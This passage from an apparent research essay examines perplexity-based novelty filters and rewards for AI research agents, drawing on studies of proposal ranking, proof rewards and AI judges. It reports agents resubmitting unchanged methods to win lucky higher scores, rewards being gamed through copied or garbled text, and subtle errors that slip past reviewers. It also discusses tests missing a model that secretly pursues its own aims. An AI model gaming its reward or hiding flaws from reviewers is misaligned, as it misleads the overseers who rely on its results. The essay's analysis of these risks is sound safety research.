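TASTE also offers some evidence for novelty scores. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel relative to the AI safety literature. The answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, compared with 0.07 to 0.23 when the models judged importance. If the ratings follow normal distributions, choosing the proposal a model rated more novel would match the researchers about 65% to 72% of the time, which is better than any model did when asked directly which proposal the researchers would prefer. The models' own choices mostly followed their judgments of importance and had little to do with their judgments of novelty.

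The scoring instructions may explain part of this. They defined the lowest score as a "typical LLM idea", so a researcher who followed them would mark down proposals that seemed like something a model would write. One researcher also supplied about 40% of the preferences, so that person's taste may have had a large influence.

The pool of proposals had also been through several rounds of selection, so it contained little nonsense. One round favoured proposals that resembled a set of 93 written by human researchers. Baig and colleagues thought this made the proposals better but less novel. A predictability filter at that stage might have removed some proposals that the round was meant to keep.

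The researchers' instructions for known work made finer distinctions than a predictability filter could. They penalised a proposal that added nothing to a widely circulated paper, but not one that matched somebody's unpublished project. If a proposal extended an existing idea, for instance by making an experiment more realistic, the researchers had to judge whether the extension was worthwhile.

### What a filter would do to 1,000 proposals

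Suppose agents write 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are worth pursuing, and a filter keeps the 200 least predictable. The table compares three possible relationships between predictability and worth. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Relationship between score and worth | Good proposals kept | Good proposals discarded | Poor proposals kept | Share of kept proposals that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
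| Unrelated | 10 | 40 | 190 | 5% |
| Unpredictable proposals are moderately more likely to be good | 20 | 30 | 180 | 10% |
| Good proposals tend to be predictable | 6 | 44 | 194 | 3% |

If the score is unrelated to worth, the filter does no better than drawing 200 proposals at random. The second row corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67, close to what models' novelty grades achieved when measured against reviewers' grades of conference papers. Such a score would double the share of good proposals among the proposals kept, which would help a reader with time for only 200, but it would also discard 30 of the 50 good ones. The third row assumes an AUROC of 0.40, which is plausible if many of the good proposals are replications and robustness checks.

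A laboratory could find out which row applied to it by having people also read a random sample of 200 of the 800 discarded proposals. If the score were unrelated to worth, they would expect to find about 10 good proposals in the kept group and about 10 in the sample. In the second row, they would expect 20 in the kept group and about 8 in the sample. But the readers would have to recognise good proposals, and TASTE suggests this is difficult.

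### Using the score without letting it decide

The filter's main advantage is its low cost. A model can score a proposal by reading it once, without running an experiment, whereas Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Even if the score is too weak to use for acceptance decisions, it could still help people choose what to look at first.

The filter could also flag repetition. If a model first reads a log of everything the agents have tried, a proposal that repeats an earlier one should become highly predictable. This would have been useful in the August study, where Chen and colleagues caught 39 attempts at cheating among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Comparing the code directly would catch exact copies more reliably, but using a likelihood score might also catch reworded ones.

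The filter should label such repeats rather than delete them, because an honest replication looks much the same. The cheating version is misleading because the agent keeps the best score and ignores the rest. A log of every run, which Wen and colleagues recommend, would let readers use the repeats to estimate how much luck affects the results.

People could also use predictability to decide which results to read first. Both celebrated and retracted papers had unusually high perplexity, so high perplexity is a poor reason to accept a result but a reasonable one to check it early. People would still need to read a random sample of the predictable results, especially because training agents to please reviewers can make the agents' errors look ordinary.

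A laboratory choosing experiments could reserve part of its computing budget for unusual proposals, leave the rest unfiltered, and compare the two groups on tests the agents had never seen. The August study did something similar for two problems. Repeating each search several times would show whether the filter had helped or the agents had just been lucky.

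## What would happen if research agents were rewarded for being unpredictable?

Perplexity can be useful for ranking finished proposals and still fail as a training target. Ranking proposals doesn't change them, but agents trained to write proposals with higher perplexity will learn whatever raises the score, which could be new ideas, rare words or broken grammar.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares training a model, selecting the best of many outputs and revising a model's prompts as ways to optimise a score. All three can raise the score by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes while the work stays the same or gets worse. Wahi finds no general ranking of their risks, because the risks depend on which outputs the evaluator misjudges. Selection can only pick from what an agent already writes, so a score that overrates gibberish does little harm if the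 agent never writes any. But training can change what the agent writes, and if the only reward is surprisal under a fixed model, the agent does best by choosing the least likely token at every step.

### Picking the best of 1,000

Suppose that score and worth follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, and measure both in standard deviations from the average. An idea with score *s* then has an expected worth of *rs*. The highest of 1,000 independent scores averages about 3.24, so

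$$E[\text{worth of the top-scoring idea}]\approx 3.24\,r.$$

The table gives this expected worth for pools of different sizes. A correlation of 1 means that the score measures worth perfectly.

| Ideas in the pool | *r* = 0.04 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.19 | 1.46 | 4.86 |

Zhang and Evans found a correlation of about 0.04 between perplexity and journal impact factor. If perplexity were as weakly correlated with an idea's worth, the idea with the highest perplexity out of 1,000 would typically be better than only 55% of them. With a correlation of 0.3, close to the weakest found between surprisal and people's ratings of metaphors, it would be better than about 83%. If the correlation were 0.04, generating a million ideas instead of 1,000 would help very little.

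The formula assumes that score and worth are related in the same way at the top of the range as in the middle. This fails if the most extreme scores come from errors or odd wording. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 ideas are garbled, with scores averaging 4 standard deviations above the rest and worth averaging 2 below. The correlation between score and worth is 0.3 among the other 990 ideas and about 0.2 across the whole pool, and keeping the higher-scoring half still raises average worth slightly. But eight or nine of the ten highest-scoring ideas are garbled, and the top one almost certainly is. The formula predicts that its worth is 0.64 standard deviations above average, but its true expected worth is 2 below. Real scores may have a similar problem, since retracted papers had about the same average perplexity as celebrated ones.

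Picking the best of many results also exaggerates success. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their automated search for alignment fixes, where each winner had the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of 2 points, the best would look about 5 points better than it was. The only cheating that worked in their search was re-running an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. One such re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard.

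### Rewards that require a correct answer

The clearest successes come from mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets software verify every step. Standard reinforcement learning mostly reinforced proofs the model was already likely to write. The trained model did better than the original when each had a few attempts at a theorem, but worse when each had hundreds.

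He and colleagues therefore gave rarer proofs a larger reward. The model made *G* = 32 attempts at each theorem, ranked from *k* = 0 for the most probable to 31 for the least. The reward was

$$R\left(1-0.25\,\frac{G-k}{G}\right),$$

where *R* is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. A correct proof earns 0.75 if it was the most probable attempt and 0.99 if it was the least probable. A wrong proof earns nothing, however improbable it is.

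With this reward, the model solved 8,065 of 9,600 theorems during training, compared with 7,860 under standard training and 7,707 for the untrained model. Other changes produced most of that gain, since a version with the same settings but no reward for rarity solved 8,008. On theorems held back from training, the reward substantially improved results when the model had many attempts and slightly worsened them when it had only one or two.

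Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, added a bonus for the average surprisal of a model's own answers to maths problems. They warn that an unlimited bonus could encourage improbable answers of low quality, so they capped it:

$$\text{total reward}=r+\omega\,\min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\;\alpha B\right)$$

Here *r* is the reward for correctness and *B* is the average surprisal. The constant κ limits the bonus to a fraction of *r*, so the bonus can't turn the penalty for an improbable wrong answer into a reward. α scales the surprisal, and ω sets the weight of the bonus.

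When Dai and colleagues used a strong bonus early in training and then removed it, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 48.2% to 50.6%. Keeping the bonus throughout training produced no average gain. The improvement is small and comes from one four-billion-parameter model. Both studies used problems with known answers, so they show that rewarding improbability can help a model find correct solutions, but not that it leads to ideas missing from the literature.

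### Rewards for looking new

Most research proposals can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) lists as an open question how to reward exploration without such checks while limiting reward hacking.

In *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory rewarded Qwen3-8B for novel research ideas. The model wrote several proposals for each question, and an online search found four related works. A proposal earned the full novelty reward if the average similarity between its embedding and those of the related works was below 0.5. The only other reward was for following the required format.

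The average novelty score rose from 49.4 to 62.1. The laboratory describes this as a significant improvement in the quality of the ideas, but its only other evidence is one before-and-after example. When asked how to predict the three-dimensional structure of RNA, the untrained model combined existing tools, while the trained one proposed a "dual-branch transformer" and a "differentiable physics engine". The second proposal is more specific, but the laboratory did not test whether it would work. An off-topic proposal could also fall below the similarity threshold and earn the reward.

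Replacing the similarity score with an AI judge could reward agents for copying. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four AI evaluators 50 ideas from published papers, without identifying details. Each evaluator rated between 42% and 100% of the ideas as novel. The one that rated all 50 as novel had retrieved the source paper for 80% of them. An agent trained on its verdicts would not be penalized for proposing published ideas.

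Xin and colleagues had more success with a model trained to judge overall quality. They trained it on 19,670 pairs of ideas, using peer reviews, citations and artificially weakened proposals to determine which idea in each pair was better. They then had it pick the best of seven AI-generated ideas on each of 60 topics, and two experts compared its choices with those of other models. Excluding ties, the experts preferred its choice to a general-purpose reward model's 82% of the time and to GPT-5.5's 63% of the time, though the second result could be due to chance.

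### New wording without better ideas

In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) pushed base models towards improbable text without training them. At each step, the software excluded any token less than 5% as likely as the most likely one. When the model was moderately uncertain, the software then favoured tokens whose embeddings were far from those of the recent text. At the strongest setting, the share of 4-grams absent from the model's training data rose from 21.5% to 45.5%. There were only 15 texts per setting, but the increase appeared for all three prompts.

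Pushing a model towards unlikely tokens did not measurably improve its ideas. In one test, the model wrote programs to pack items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, and the programs were no better than those from ordinary sampling. In another, an AI judge rated the model's stories 2.97 out of 10 for surprise, compared with 3.48 for stories from ordinary sampling. There were only ten stories per setting, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of half a point.

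Ono Filho also tried improbable prompts, such as pairs of distant concepts. Claude Opus 5 developed each prompt into an idea, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared the idea with its nearest known equivalent. Ordinary requests did at least as well as every kind of improbable prompt. The correlation between a prompt's improbability and the idea's judged novelty was between -0.2 and 0.2. With about 15 ideas for each of five kinds of prompt, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest relationship. It also didn't measure how improbable the ideas themselves were.

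Interrupting a story every few hundred tokens with a sentence that led it somewhere new raised judged surprise by 1.2 to 1.4 points compared with only discouraging repetition. In the packing task, similar interruptions raised the average number of distinct working programs per run from 1.8 to 5.1, but the best program was no better. More variety can still be useful if a reliable test picks out the good results.

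The story experiment also suggests that an agent trained on a judge's scores could learn to recycle old text that the judge can no longer see. The judge in the experiment saw only the preceding 600 tokens. When the same four sentences kept interrupting the story, every 150 to 300 tokens, the model often repeated what it had written after the same sentence earlier. Between 65% and 80% of the judged passages were mostly copies, and the judge gave them credit for surprise and for connecting distant parts of the story. With interruptions every 150 tokens, excluding the copies reduced the gain in surprise only from 1.42 to 1.19 points, but it cut the gain in connection from 2.37 to 0.71.

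### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Worthless ideas waste computing time, but a convincing mistake in alignment research could lead a laboratory to deploy a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues argued in May 2026 that this could happen even if no agent sabotages the research.

Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what honesty tests reveal about how a more capable model will behave once deployed. If people reward agents for work that looks right to them, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that people don't notice. Suppose that 80 of 100 flawed papers have obvious errors and 20 have subtle ones. Reviewers who catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones will let through 8 papers with obvious errors and 18 with subtle ones. The share of flawed papers with subtle errors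 then rises from 20% to 69%, and training on the reviewers' approval would increase it further.

Bowkis and colleagues expect some of the agents' mistakes to be unlike human ones. For instance, an agent might reveal a test's purpose to the model being tested by naming a file `scheming_test.py`. Some arguments may also become too hard for people to follow. Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same errors, so ten papers that agree may provide much less evidence than they seem to.

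Suppose that ten tests each have an even chance of missing a model that secretly pursues its own aims. If the misses are independent, all ten tests will miss it about once in 1,000 cases. But if the tests share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false and would make them all useless, the chance that all ten miss it is about 10%. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the false assumption, but Bowkis and colleagues worry that a laboratory might deploy the model before that happened.

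They do not discuss predictability scores. The left column below gives their claims, and the right column gives inferences from them.

| Claim by Bowkis and colleagues | Inference about a predictability score |
|---|---|
| Agents that share weights and data make correlated errors | A related scoring model finds a shared error predictable, so the error looks like established knowledge |
| Agents make mistakes that don't resemble human ones | A reward for unpredictability may encourage more of these mistakes |
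| People may be unable to follow some arguments | An output that no model predicts may be one that no available reviewer can check |
| Optimising for approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss | Rewarding approval and unpredictability together may favour strange work with hidden flaws |

The first inference partly supports rewarding unpredictability. If every model wrongly predicts that honesty in short conversations carries over to long tasks, a paper that corrects this error will be unpredictable to all of them and score highly. But a novelty reward would also favour many surprising claims that are false. The greater danger is that a laboratory treats predictable claims as settled and checks them less carefully, which would make the shared error harder to find.

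The third inference has clear exceptions. A proof in Lean can be very improbable and still easy to check, and anyone may be able to verify a surprising counterexample. The concern applies mainly to conceptual research.

### What could make a novelty reward safer?

The best-supported approach is to combine a reward for unpredictability with an independent check of correctness. This worked for Lean proofs and maths answers, and AutoDiscovery and measures that combine originality with quality also require more than improbable wording. The check should be one that the agents have not already optimised for. With Chen and colleagues' surprise filter, for example, the sycophancy method worked on the benchmarks but not in the audit.

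Limiting the reward may help too. Dai and colleagues' results support capping it and removing it before training ends, though only for maths problems with checkable answers.

Using scoring models unrelated to the agents should make it harder for an agent to succeed by exploiting one model's quirks, but the evidence that this provides much independence is weak. Bao and colleagues found that perplexity scores from different model families agree closely, and models from different companies propose similar hypotheses. In Ono Filho's study, judges from two model families had a rank correlation of 0.65 to 0.85, depending on the sample and the quality they rated. For surprise, the main judge's rank correlation with the combined ratings of three human readers was 0.58. The readers often disagreed with one another, which would lower that figure, but agreement between two AI judges doesn't show that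 people would agree with them.

The case for auditing a random sample of discarded work is based on statistics rather than on experiments with research agents. If 1% of discarded proposals are valuable, a sample of 200 has an 87% chance of containing at least one, though TASTE suggests auditors may not recognise it.

Auditing is harder when the reward is part of training, because the agent may stop writing proposals that score too low, and reviewers can't check unwritten proposals for valuable ideas. A laboratory could keep a copy of the agent that never received the novelty reward, give both versions the same problems, and have reviewers compare the proposals without knowing which version wrote them. It would then need to carry out some proposals from each version, since reviewers can misjudge ideas they have only read about.
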